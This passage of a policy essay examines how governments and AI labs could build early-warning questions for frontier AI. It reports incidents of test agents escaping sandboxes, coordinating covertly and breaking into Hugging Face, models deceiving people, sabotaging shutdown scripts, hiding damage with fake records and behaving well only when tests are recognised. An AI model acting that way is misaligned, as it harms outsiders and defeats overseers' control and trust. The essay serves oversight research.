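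| Models under test entering real systems, summer 2026 | Sabotage inside an organisation, but not harm to outsiders from tests | OpenAI's staff and Hugging Face; Anthropic's later search | About 55 days at OpenAI | Not heeding alerts at OpenAI, not asking at Anthropic |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Nothing close | Anthropic | About two months | Not asking |
| Weaknesses in encryption, 2026 | Cyberattack in general, and quantum computers | Testers at the AI companies | Months, but the dates are secret | None clear so far |

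### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Anyone could download R1, and it did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. A week after R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and President Trump described R1 as a wake-up call.

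President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed on 24 October 2024, gave officials 90 days to review the National Intelligence Priorities Framework so that they could better spot foreign intelligence threats to the American AI industry, such as the theft of secrets. The deadline fell two days after R1 appeared. The memorandum also ordered an economic assessment of the American industry's competitive advantage, which is closer to the question raised by R1's release. The framework's secret rankings may have covered Chinese models too.

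The government's usual sign of an advanced model would not have helped. American rules singled out models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A common rule of thumb estimates that number as six times the number of parameters a model uses at once, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1:

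6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. R1 needed further training, but probably far too little to close the gap. Officials had chosen the threshold for reporting rules and export controls, though, not to warn them about China.

Public information was enough to foresee DeepSeek's R1. The company had offered a preview of it on 20 November 2024, and the figure that later caused much of the alarm, about $5.6 million for V3's final training run, had been public since late December. An official who had to answer the question "When will a Chinese developer match OpenAI's best reasoning model?" would probably have noticed the preview and had two months' notice. What the official could have done in that time is less clear, since chip controls work slowly and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

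The Commerce Department asked the question after DeepSeek had released R1, when it told its AI standards centre in June 2025 to assess foreign systems. The centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September, eight months after the release.

### The rise in hacking ability

The companies were better prepared for AI models that could hack. OpenAI's framework had covered cyberattacks since its first version in December 2023, and there were plenty of early signs. In November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. In June 2026, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of such attacks in a joint statement, saying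 "the timeline is not years, it is months."

OpenAI tightened security before it was sure that Astra had crossed its critical threshold. After confirming the result, it still planned a broad release, but Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would get the model's most powerful hacking abilities at first. Of the five cases, this is the best evidence that requirements can work for AI, because OpenAI wrote a question, ran a test and changed a decision based on the answer.

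This evidence still comes from one company, which set its own threshold and graded its own test. Outsiders cannot tell whether the precautions prevented an attack. Anthropic caught the 2025 attack by monitoring how customers used its models, and its main safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

To find out how well a model can hack, testers have to let it try. So OpenAI switched off some of its safeguards and ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to have no open internet connection. OpenAI's technical report describes the incident that followed.

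On 8 May 2026 an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet. It could not reach them, so it tried to break out and failed. Within a week, other agents were leaving each other notes in a storage system meant for software packages. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed an agent using the notes and going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the storage system to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

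The agents used the storage system so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The company shut the system down and made repairs. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got out again the next day through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to their test.

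Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been broken into. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's investigators found evidence that OpenAI's models were probably responsible on 20 July, only after another alert the day before. By then, about 55 days had passed since the internal team's observation in late May, 23 since the June alert and seven since the intrusion ended. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

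OpenAI's monitoring collected much of the necessary evidence. The main failure was that nobody with the authority to stop the tests recognised how important that evidence was. OpenAI says even after the crash in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or did not appreciate what it meant.

OpenAI's framework also left out the question of whether agents in separate tests might work together, which neither its "undermining safeguards" research category nor its cyber levels covered. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on the message board. The June responders had seen the board. If they had been asked to look for cooperation, they might have treated the board as the most alarming part of the alert rather than as an explanation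 for it.

The delay may have made the problem worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. The agents that built a new message board in July came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was running.

Stopping the June test might not have been enough to prevent the intrusion. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August would probably have led to a pause, because the June alert was genuine. But OpenAI shut down the storage system on 5 July and repaired it, and agents still escaped the day after testing resumed. To prevent the intrusion, staff would probably have had to pause testing until they understood why the agents kept trying to get out.

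An early sign of this behaviour had been public for almost two years. In its September 2024 safety report on o1, OpenAI described a hacking exercise in which the software the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test's setup, used it to reach the system running the exercise, and got the answer that way. OpenAI noted then that the model had gathered extra resources when its goal turned out to be impossible, which is roughly what the agents did in May 2026.

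### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure raised a question that other companies could ask about their own tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the cases by searching old test transcripts and urged other laboratories to do the same. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's later assessment adds that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access.

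A list of dangerous capabilities was the wrong tool for this problem. Someone needed to check the connection before each test, and a short automatic check might have been enough. This was a question about the tester's own side, like a brigade commander's critical question of whether the reserve has fuel.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more. Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. If a search wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, staff would have had about 141 false alarms to read the first time and 481,000 the second. Searching every transcript can therefore take far more staff time than checking a few suspicious tests.

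Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case from that summer, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to deceive a person there. Checking the connection would not have helped, because the testers already knew about it and needed to watch what the model did online. Anthropic has since added an alarm meant to detect escape attempts as they happen.

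### Had anyone asked whether the tests were safe?

None of the published thresholds for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind covered harm to outsiders from the tests themselves. Some documents covered related risks. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) examined the danger of models acting against their developers' wishes and rated the risk of this contributing to a catastrophe as very low, though not negligible. It also noted that Anthropic's policy had so far taken effect mainly because of human misuse.

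In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with "that organization's systems or decision-making". That question would cover a model that sabotaged Anthropic's safety research, but it would not clearly cover one that attacked a stranger's server during Anthropic's tests.

The EU code of practice, published a year before the incidents, probably came closest. It treats a model that might copy itself out or commit sabotage as a kind of insider threat, and requires companies to use sandboxes. But a sandbox is only a precaution, and OpenAI had one. An intelligence requirement would also have covered how the company would know if the sandbox had failed, and who would then stop the test.

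*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed American law that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the government's order. It would also require them to report certain serious events, but only those that happened outside "structured testing". The draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the intrusion. Its sponsors cited the intrusion when they introduced the bill ten days later, but the bill as written probably would not have required OpenAI to report it.

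This exemption makes some sense, but only while the test stays closed. A model that behaves badly in a closed test has usually harmed nobody, and a duty to report every case might discourage testing.

### The false police tip

Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by the US government. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

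No capability threshold would have caught this. Haiku 4.5 was a small model that Anthropic had released the previous October, and filling in a form on a public website takes very little skill. The danger came from what the model tended to do and what it had access to.

The summer's searches were also poorly suited to finding the tip, because they looked for models that had entered other people's systems without permission, and anyone may send a message through a public form. A broader question, such as "Which of our models can change anything outside the company, and what did they change this week?", might have found it in days, but someone would also have had to read a great many harmless form submissions.

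### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption protects messages and bank transfers by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. Cryptanalysis is the search for shortcuts. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two shortcuts that its researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other attacked a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, but both were indications, in Grabo's sense, of what might come next.

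More serious discoveries stayed secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies and the government had been discussing this privately since the summer.

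On 2 December NSA officials and two other government offices announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, in which the companies said that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that they test models' cryptographic abilities before release.

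So somebody at each company was asking about cryptanalysis, even though none of the thresholds in the Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind frameworks mentions it. The companies' hacking tests had included cryptographic puzzles for years. But these puzzles normally contain a deliberate mistake for the model to find, so a good score is weak evidence that the model could find an unknown weakness in a cipher that experts trust.

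The government had asked a related question. In June Trump had signed an order on "advanced cryptographic attacks" to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. The usual fear was that a future quantum computer would break today's encryption, but AI turned out to offer another way to break it. Luckily, the planned remedy still works because, according to the companies, the new standards use different mathematics without these weaknesses. In Iraq, by contrast, watching for centrifuges did little to reveal the calutrons. It would be safer to ask how soon anyone could break the encryption a country depends on, by any method.

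A published requirement would probably not have led to an earlier discovery, since the companies were already looking. But it might have settled in advance whom to tell and which systems to replace first. Outsiders cannot judge how quickly the companies and the government responded, because the companies are withholding the dates of the discoveries. Both plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. That may still be too late for some secrets, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and keep them until there is a way to read them.

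It is also unclear how serious the weaknesses are. The experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still recommended switching quickly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses from several specialists, some of whom think that elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used method, is affected. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, already knew about the weaknesses, in which case the discovery would not have surprised the agency.

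The NSA's response may make the next question harder to answer. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the research down and had proposed conditions for resuming it, including security clearances and a first look at any findings. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, which is reasonable when the companies guard it themselves. But if foreign laboratories are making the same progress, American companies that stop this research will lose their best way of finding out how far that progress has gone.

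### How much of this is hindsight?

The right question is easy to write after the event. In April 2026, "Are models in separate tests talking to each other?" would have competed with questions about whether models were copying themselves, corrupting their training data, hiding their abilities or misleading the people who graded them, all of which serious researchers worried about. OpenAI says only that some early signals could have triggered a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". The former head of CISA similarly wrote in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) that ambiguous evidence looks unmistakable once disaster arrives.

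For example, OpenAI has not said how many alerts like the June one its staff received that spring. Letting the test continue was careless if there were three, but most people on call would have made the same decision if there were 300 and almost all came from models doing what a hacking test requires.

The score also depends on how generously one reads the lists, because a list of broad headings will seem to have predicted almost anything. The heading "cyberattack" could cover three of the five surprises (the rise in hacking ability, the break-ins during tests and the weaknesses in encryption). But only the rise in hacking ability had a threshold that fitted what happened and led to a decision. Colby's Key Intelligence Questions had the same defect, since nearly every topic fell under one of them.

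We can't tell from these five cases, or from the six older surprises, how often a question produced nothing. The companies' frameworks have covered biological weapons from the start, and no frontier model is publicly known to have made an attack possible. The worry may have been exaggerated, the safeguards may have worked, or the attack may be yet to come. Whichever is true, the tests and safeguards cost money, and some of them stop biologists from getting help with legitimate work.

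A fairer test would start with the questions rather than the surprises. One person could take every question in the frameworks as they stood on 1 January 2025 and record what it cost to investigate, what the investigation found, and whether any decision changed. A second person, who had not seen the questions, could list the most important AI developments since then, and the two could compare their records. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

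## What would a good set of requirements for AI look like?

Four groups published ideas for monitoring advanced AI before the break-ins of July 2026, so hindsight did not shape those ideas. Between them, the groups adapt the Cold War warning method to AI, list traces that outsiders could look for, track the abilities that come before dangerous ones, and measure AI's share of the work in AI research. All four offer useful indicators, but none ties its indicators to a particular decision with a deadline.

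### Seven signs that have already appeared

The Institute for Security and Technology lists seven indicators of loss of control. Five are deception, manipulation, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, and behaviour that drifts over time. Another is scheming, in which a model pretends to share people's goals while pursuing others. The last is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong goal because pursuing that goal earned the same rewards in training as pursuing the right one. For example, a chatbot trained to get high ratings may learn to agree with everybody.

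The institute says all seven have already appeared, so analysts learn little from another sighting. Suppose testers find some deception in 99% of models that are heading for loss of control and in 95% of models that are not. Finding deception would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, which hardly changes the odds that a model is heading for loss of control. Some of the institute's examples are even weaker evidence. It counts security flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation and cites a study that found them in about 12% of more than 7,700 files, but human programmers write insecure code too.

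Narrower indicators would be more useful. The institute describes experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, some models still sabotaged the script, though less often. "Disables its shutdown script after a clear order not to" is a better indicator than "self-preservation", because testers can count how often each new model does it. But nobody can calculate the indicator's likelihood ratio from past cases, because there has been no full loss of control.

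The institute's levels are meant to separate minor sightings from serious ones. The table shortens them and compares them with the incidents of summer 2026.

| Level | Main signs | Did the summer's incidents show them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None observed | No longer applies |
| 1 | Indicators seen only in research or controlled tests | Arguably, since every incident began as a test |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies with the same finding | Yes, and this is the institute's rating |
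| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators in one system | Two indicators at Hugging Face |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm | Three indicators in the UK test |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrections do not work, and harm occurs at scale | No |

The Level 2 rating comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026). It argues that the models had affected real systems and that the incidents all involved unauthorised acquisition of resources. But it also finds deception and manipulation in the UK AI Security Institute's case. That makes three indicators, which is a sign of Level 4. The scale is unclear about whether a level needs all its signs or only one. Level 2 is reasonable if all are needed, because the incidents were not widespread, but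 the rating should be Level 4 if one is enough.

On that looser reading, Level 4 had already been reached when the scale was introduced. The February report introducing it describes a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 and then created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage. The institute sees deception, self-preservation and scheming in that pattern of behaviour. An official who had promised to act at Level 4 would therefore already have been obliged to act when the report came out.

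Part of the problem is that the levels combine how bad an incident was with how often and where such incidents happen. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, instead grade loss of control by its severity and how long it lasts. The summer's incidents would probably fall in their mildest category, "deviation", because people stopped them and the damage was limited.

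Both scales mostly describe what has already happened. An official who hears "Level 2" learns how serious the recent incidents were but not whether worse ones are likely. Britain's terrorism threat levels, which the Institute for Security and Technology cites as a model, state how likely an attack is. In the institute's *Q&A* about the February report, one of its authors says the levels should help policymakers see when to pause and intervene. To do that, each level would need a forecast and a list of actions.

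### Traces that outsiders could look for

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked what people outside the AI companies could detect. Working through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, they interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and open-source investigation. They rated 12 observable traces by how feasible and how valuable each would be to detect.

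| | High feasibility | Medium feasibility | Low feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High value** | Worrying conversations that users share; doing far more than a task requires, or using great skill for a trivial goal | Network traffic to the companies that run frontier models; plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Unexpected connections, or copying across networks |
| **Medium value** | Purchasing and budget records; public code and leaked passwords; incident databases | Suppliers' security; statistical fingerprints of AI agents; odd chains of decisions | – |
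| **Low value** | – | Activity at a pace no human could keep up | – |

The paper considers two kinds of threat. In one, an AI agent escapes and gathers resources. In the other, an agent that an institution has legitimately installed goes beyond what its operators intended. Bollinger and colleagues would invest first in detecting the second kind, because it requires only abilities that AI already has. They cite a December 2025 case in which an Amazon coding agent, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

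These ratings are informed guesses. Only three of the experts assessed the behavioural signs, and the paper says that nobody has validated its methods on real incidents. It does not estimate how often each trace would appear when nothing was wrong. For example, coding agents often change files that nobody asked them to touch, so excessive thoroughness could be easy to spot but have little diagnostic value.

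The break-in at Hugging Face, about three weeks after the paper came out, was an early test. It closely matched one of the two top-rated traces, since the agents used the skills of professional hackers to look up the answers to a test. But Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own servers, and someone searching public data would probably have seen nothing until the company announced it. The agents also sent instructions through public file-sharing sites. The paper describes such unexpected external connections as hard to detect unless regulators can see private network records.

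So public traces are more useful for finding patterns across many incidents than for warning about a particular one. Bollinger and colleagues largely agree. They call open-source methods complementary and say that on their own they cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

### Abilities that come first

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests watching for skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For instance, a model must be able to recognise a test before it can behave well only when tested. Developers would order these skills from basic ones to those just short of a "red line". They would tell government AI safety institutes about each skill as soon as they found it, before releasing the model.

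A precursor skill is more informative when it is missing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. Every model with the ability also has the precursor, but so do 60% of models without the ability. Finding the precursor raises the chance to only about 16%, while its absence rules out the ability.

However, testers sometimes fail to bring out a model's skill. If they miss the precursor in one in five models that have it, a negative result leaves a 4% chance of danger instead of none. That may still be too high if the danger is a biological weapon.

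The method also assumes there is only one route to the dangerous ability. Analysts who treated centrifuges as a necessary step towards an Iraqi bomb would have ruled out Iraq's actual programme. Similarly, an AI agent that lacks a skill might use a software tool that supplies it or get help from another agent. Precursors are therefore best used to decide which models to test more thoroughly, and a missing precursor should never be the only reason to stop looking.

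### One requirement in full

Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in ability. They propose tracking how many experiments AI agents run and for how long, how much of the code they write, how often they make errors, and what kinds of problem researchers give them. They want clear triggers for reconsidering plans, but warn against tripwires that set off a fixed response, because AI has passed one remarkable milestone after another with little change in policy. These two views are compatible if, once a threshold is crossed, a named person must decide by a certain date how to respond.

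Some of these figures already exist. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how much AI contributes to their research, but that neither has proposed levels at which those measures would trigger limits.

The example below turns such measures into a requirement. Its dates and thresholds are invented, except where a source is named.

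**The question** is "Is any developer likely to have AI carry out most of its AI research by 1 June 2027?" The wording is "most" rather than "all" because AI could speed up research substantially before it automates research completely, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out. Here "most" means that AI leads more than half the work. On a scale from the research group Epoch AI, AI leads a task if it does most of it from a general request while a person supervises and approves the results.

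Suppose a government must decide whether to have outsiders inspect a developer's safeguards before the developer uses a new model for research. An unnecessary inspection would delay useful work and take up scarce experts' time. If the government skips a necessary one, the developer could start relying on a model that nobody outside the company has checked.

A good requirement states **the latest useful date** for an answer. One developer plans to start using its next model for research on 1 June 2027. The government needs two weeks to decide, three to arrange access and six for the inspection, so it needs an answer 11 weeks earlier, by 16 March. If the developer brings its plans forward, the deadline will be earlier too.

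**The essential elements and indicators.** The question breaks down into four smaller ones.

| Essential element | Indicator | Source | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much research does AI lead? | Share of a random sample of projects that AI led | Project records, with outsiders checking the grades | Monthly |
| Is research getting faster as a result? | Computing power that the newest training methods need to reach a fixed score, compared with older methods | Small training runs that outsiders can repeat | Quarterly |
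| What do people still contribute? | How often people redirect or redo AI's work; what happens to research when staff or AI tools are unavailable | Work logs and interviews | Monthly, and after each holiday or outage |
| Where do money and computing power go? | Spending on computing compared with research staff; share of computing that AI agents use | Confidential company reports, public estimates and job advertisements | Quarterly |

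Several of these resemble the measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The paper suggests that governments set up confidential reporting for commercially sensitive figures, such as how a company divides its computing power. Outsiders can estimate some of these figures from public sources, which gives the government a rough check on what the company reports.

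The pace of research during holidays and AI outages may be the most revealing of these indicators. If good research continues at nearly full speed while most researchers are away, AI is probably doing most of it. If research barely slows when the AI tools fail for a day, people are probably still doing most of the work. Neither sign is perfect. For example, staff can set up a week of experiments before they leave, so somebody would have to check whether the agents chose any new experiments themselves.

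Interviews can show whether people still understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose asking researchers to explain selected projects to an auditor without help from AI. A researcher who cannot explain a result may not really be supervising the work. But people forget their own work too, so the auditors would need to compare these explanations with explanations of projects that humans led.

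The government should not rely much on staff surveys. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025. Those tools are now badly out of date, but METR still warns that well-calibrated answers are difficult to get when companies ask staff how AI affects their work.

**Alert threshold.** Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, according to company figures that Bodkin and colleagues quote. Suppose the share rises by three percentage points a month, and the government needs a month to confirm an alarming result with a second sample and then 11 weeks to act. The share would rise by about ten points in that time, so if the government wants to have acted by the time it reaches 50%, the alert threshold should be 40%. If the share were rising by six points a month, the threshold would have to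 be 29%, which Anthropic had almost reached in August.

The sample must also be big enough. If the true share is 40%, an estimate from a sample of 100 projects could easily be off by ten percentage points, and one from 400 projects by five. The government should require support from at least one of the other three elements before it orders an inspection, because AI might lead hundreds of small projects while people lead the few that matter.

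**Evidence against.** The government should lower its estimate if people keep redoing a large part of AI's work, if the company keeps hiring researchers to do the same jobs as before, or if AI's share of the work rises but research does not speed up. Sarma and colleagues note that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace. Analysts should record such evidence as carefully as they record alarming signs, which the KGB apparently failed to do with RYAN.

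**Expiry.** The requirement lapses on 1 June 2027 unless the official who uses it reviews the indicators and renews it with a new expiry date.

Going by the public figures, the answer for Anthropic in August was "not yet". Anthropic's November statement that it had met its own research threshold does not settle the question, because it was based on the pace of progress and on forecasts. The government would need monthly samples, because a single month's figure cannot show whether a 26% share will pass 50% within months or level off as AI reaches the harder parts of research.

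### Why the share of code that AI writes is no longer enough

The table omits the best-known measure of AI's role in AI research, the share of code that AI writes. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's production code before February 2025 and over 80% by the second quarter of 2026. Bodkin and colleagues put AI's share of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 75% or more.

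In early 2025, a company that reported that AI wrote 75% of its code would have stood out. Now all three companies report at least that much, regardless of how much their AI contributes to the rest of the research. Suppose the share is this high at 99% of companies whose AI does most of their research, and at 90% of leading companies whose AI does not. A high share would then be weak evidence that AI does most of a company's research, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than four-fifths of its code but leads about a quarter of the work.

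Writing code is also only part of research, which includes choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and checking results. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI does it instantly, the project still takes 70% as long, so research becomes only about 1.4 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

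Even when AI writes a high share of the code, people may still write about as much as before. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If people write 20% of that, they write 1.6 times the total 2024 amount, and if they write 10%, they write 0.8 times that amount. This is only a rough check, because the share and the output figure may not cover exactly the same code. But it shows that AI's share can rise because AI adds new code as well as because it replaces people.

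The measure could become useful again if it fell. A company that went from 85% to 50% would probably have found a serious problem with AI-written code, and a government would want to know what it was.

### How indicators wear out

The share of code stopped being useful because it rose almost everywhere at once. Tests of AI models lose their usefulness in a similar way. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test appeared in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many later models scored in the high 80s, so the test no longer distinguished between them.

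This can now happen within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of it and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup. For an agency that reviewed its indicators every January, the test would have gone from far too hard to nearly too easy between two reviews.

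The same model scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so it could fall above or below a 90% threshold depending on the software around it. A requirement therefore has to specify the setup. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually more worrying, because an attacker would also adapt the software.

A benchmark can stop being useful before models reach the top score. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault inflates scores and the second lowers them, so simply adding or subtracting a few points can't correct them.

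Developers and agents may also adapt to what others watch for. Bollinger and colleagues describe an AI agent that submitted code for 56 hours without a break, which no human could do. This was a good clue, but the next agent's owner could tell it to work only during office hours. In the example requirement, a company could try to avoid an inspection by counting more projects as led by people. So outsiders should check the grades, and the requirement also uses measures that are harder to relabel, such as computing power.

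Sarma and colleagues recommend using several kinds of test that lose their usefulness at different rates, including some with secret questions and some that get new questions every month. It would also help to decide in advance when to retire an indicator. For example, an agency could start preparing a replacement once half the leading models score above 70%, then run both indicators for a few months to compare their trends. This approach costs more than keeping a fixed list of indicators, and few people understand the tests.

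### When a model recognises the test

A reassuring result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage its developer's research given the opportunity. Suppose also that a test detects nine out of ten such models and never flags a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2%.

Now suppose a model that would commit sabotage recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then exposes only 45% of such models, and a pass lowers the chance that the model would commit sabotage only to 12%. A failure would still be conclusive, but a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety. If the developer does not know how often the model recognises tests, it cannot tell whether a pass lowers the chance to 2% or 12%.

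Training a model to pass tests may make this worse. The Institute for Security and Technology describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hidden harmful behaviour and then tried to remove it. Sometimes the safety training instead taught the models to recognise tests better and hide the behaviour. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiments show that this can happen but not how common it is.

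Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In one of the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, Claude noted that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, and that this was "not okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology takes this as a sign that a model can keep pursuing a goal after its reasoning has flagged a problem. It is less clear what Claude would have done if it had been sure the systems were real.

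Apollo Research argues that evaluators now need deeper access to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Another remedy is to rely less on tests and more on evidence from real work, which is why the example requirement mostly uses project records and spending. But real work may never give a model the opportunity that a test creates on purpose.

### Where the comparison with armies breaks down

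Military warning analysts assume that someone has decided, or might decide, to attack. Grabo's five questions cover leaders' aims, options and willingness to take risks. With AI, there may be no one whose intentions analysts can assess. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the agents in the summer's incidents seemed to be trying to finish the task they had been given and showed no sign of a broader goal. An analyst looking for hostile intentions could have read every log and found nothing alarming until the agents were inside someone else's servers.

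With AI, analysts also lose the background knowledge that helps them interpret human adversaries. When they discover a new Russian hacking group, they can draw on decades of research on what such groups want. But one investigator told Bollinger and colleagues that comparing AI with human attackers was "more restrictive than helpful". Their paper describes an agent that was told to get its code accepted. When a reviewer rejected the code, the agent tried to damage the reviewer's reputation, which few analysts would have listed as an indicator.

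The order of events is also less predictable for AI than for a military attack. An army has to move fuel and ammunition before it attacks, so if no supply lorries are moving, an attack is probably not imminent. Bollinger and colleagues think the "kill chain", a standard model that divides a cyberattack into successive stages, is the least useful of the three frameworks they considered, because an AI agent may not follow any such sequence. A new ability may appear during training, or when somebody connects an old model to a new tool. Analysts therefore can't assume they will see an early stage first, which is one more reason to keep a reserve for unlisted dangers.

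Some physical requirements remain. Frontier models need a lot of computing power, which, according to the paper, only a few cloud providers supply. An escaped agent that kept using a frontier model would probably have to send its requests to one of them. But this would not help detect an agent that stayed inside its developer's own network, where heavy use is normal, or a smaller model running on someone's own computer.

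The military method works better for watching the companies that build AI. A developer has leaders, a budget and a plan, and must order chips and find electricity long before it trains a much larger model. It may also have reasons to hide its work from competitors or the government. This is why the example requirement focuses on developers. Whether a company is about to hand most of its research to AI depends on people's decisions, and intelligence services have much more practice with those than with the behaviour of a model.

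## Who can collect the answers, and who must act on them?

The example requirement relies on project records, work logs and spending figures that belong to private companies. Most of the leading developers are American, while the CIA and the NSA mainly collect foreign intelligence. An American official might therefore find it legally easier to learn about a secret model in Hangzhou than about one in San Francisco. Ranking a question highly does not help if no collector may lawfully obtain the answer.

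### Limits on collecting at home

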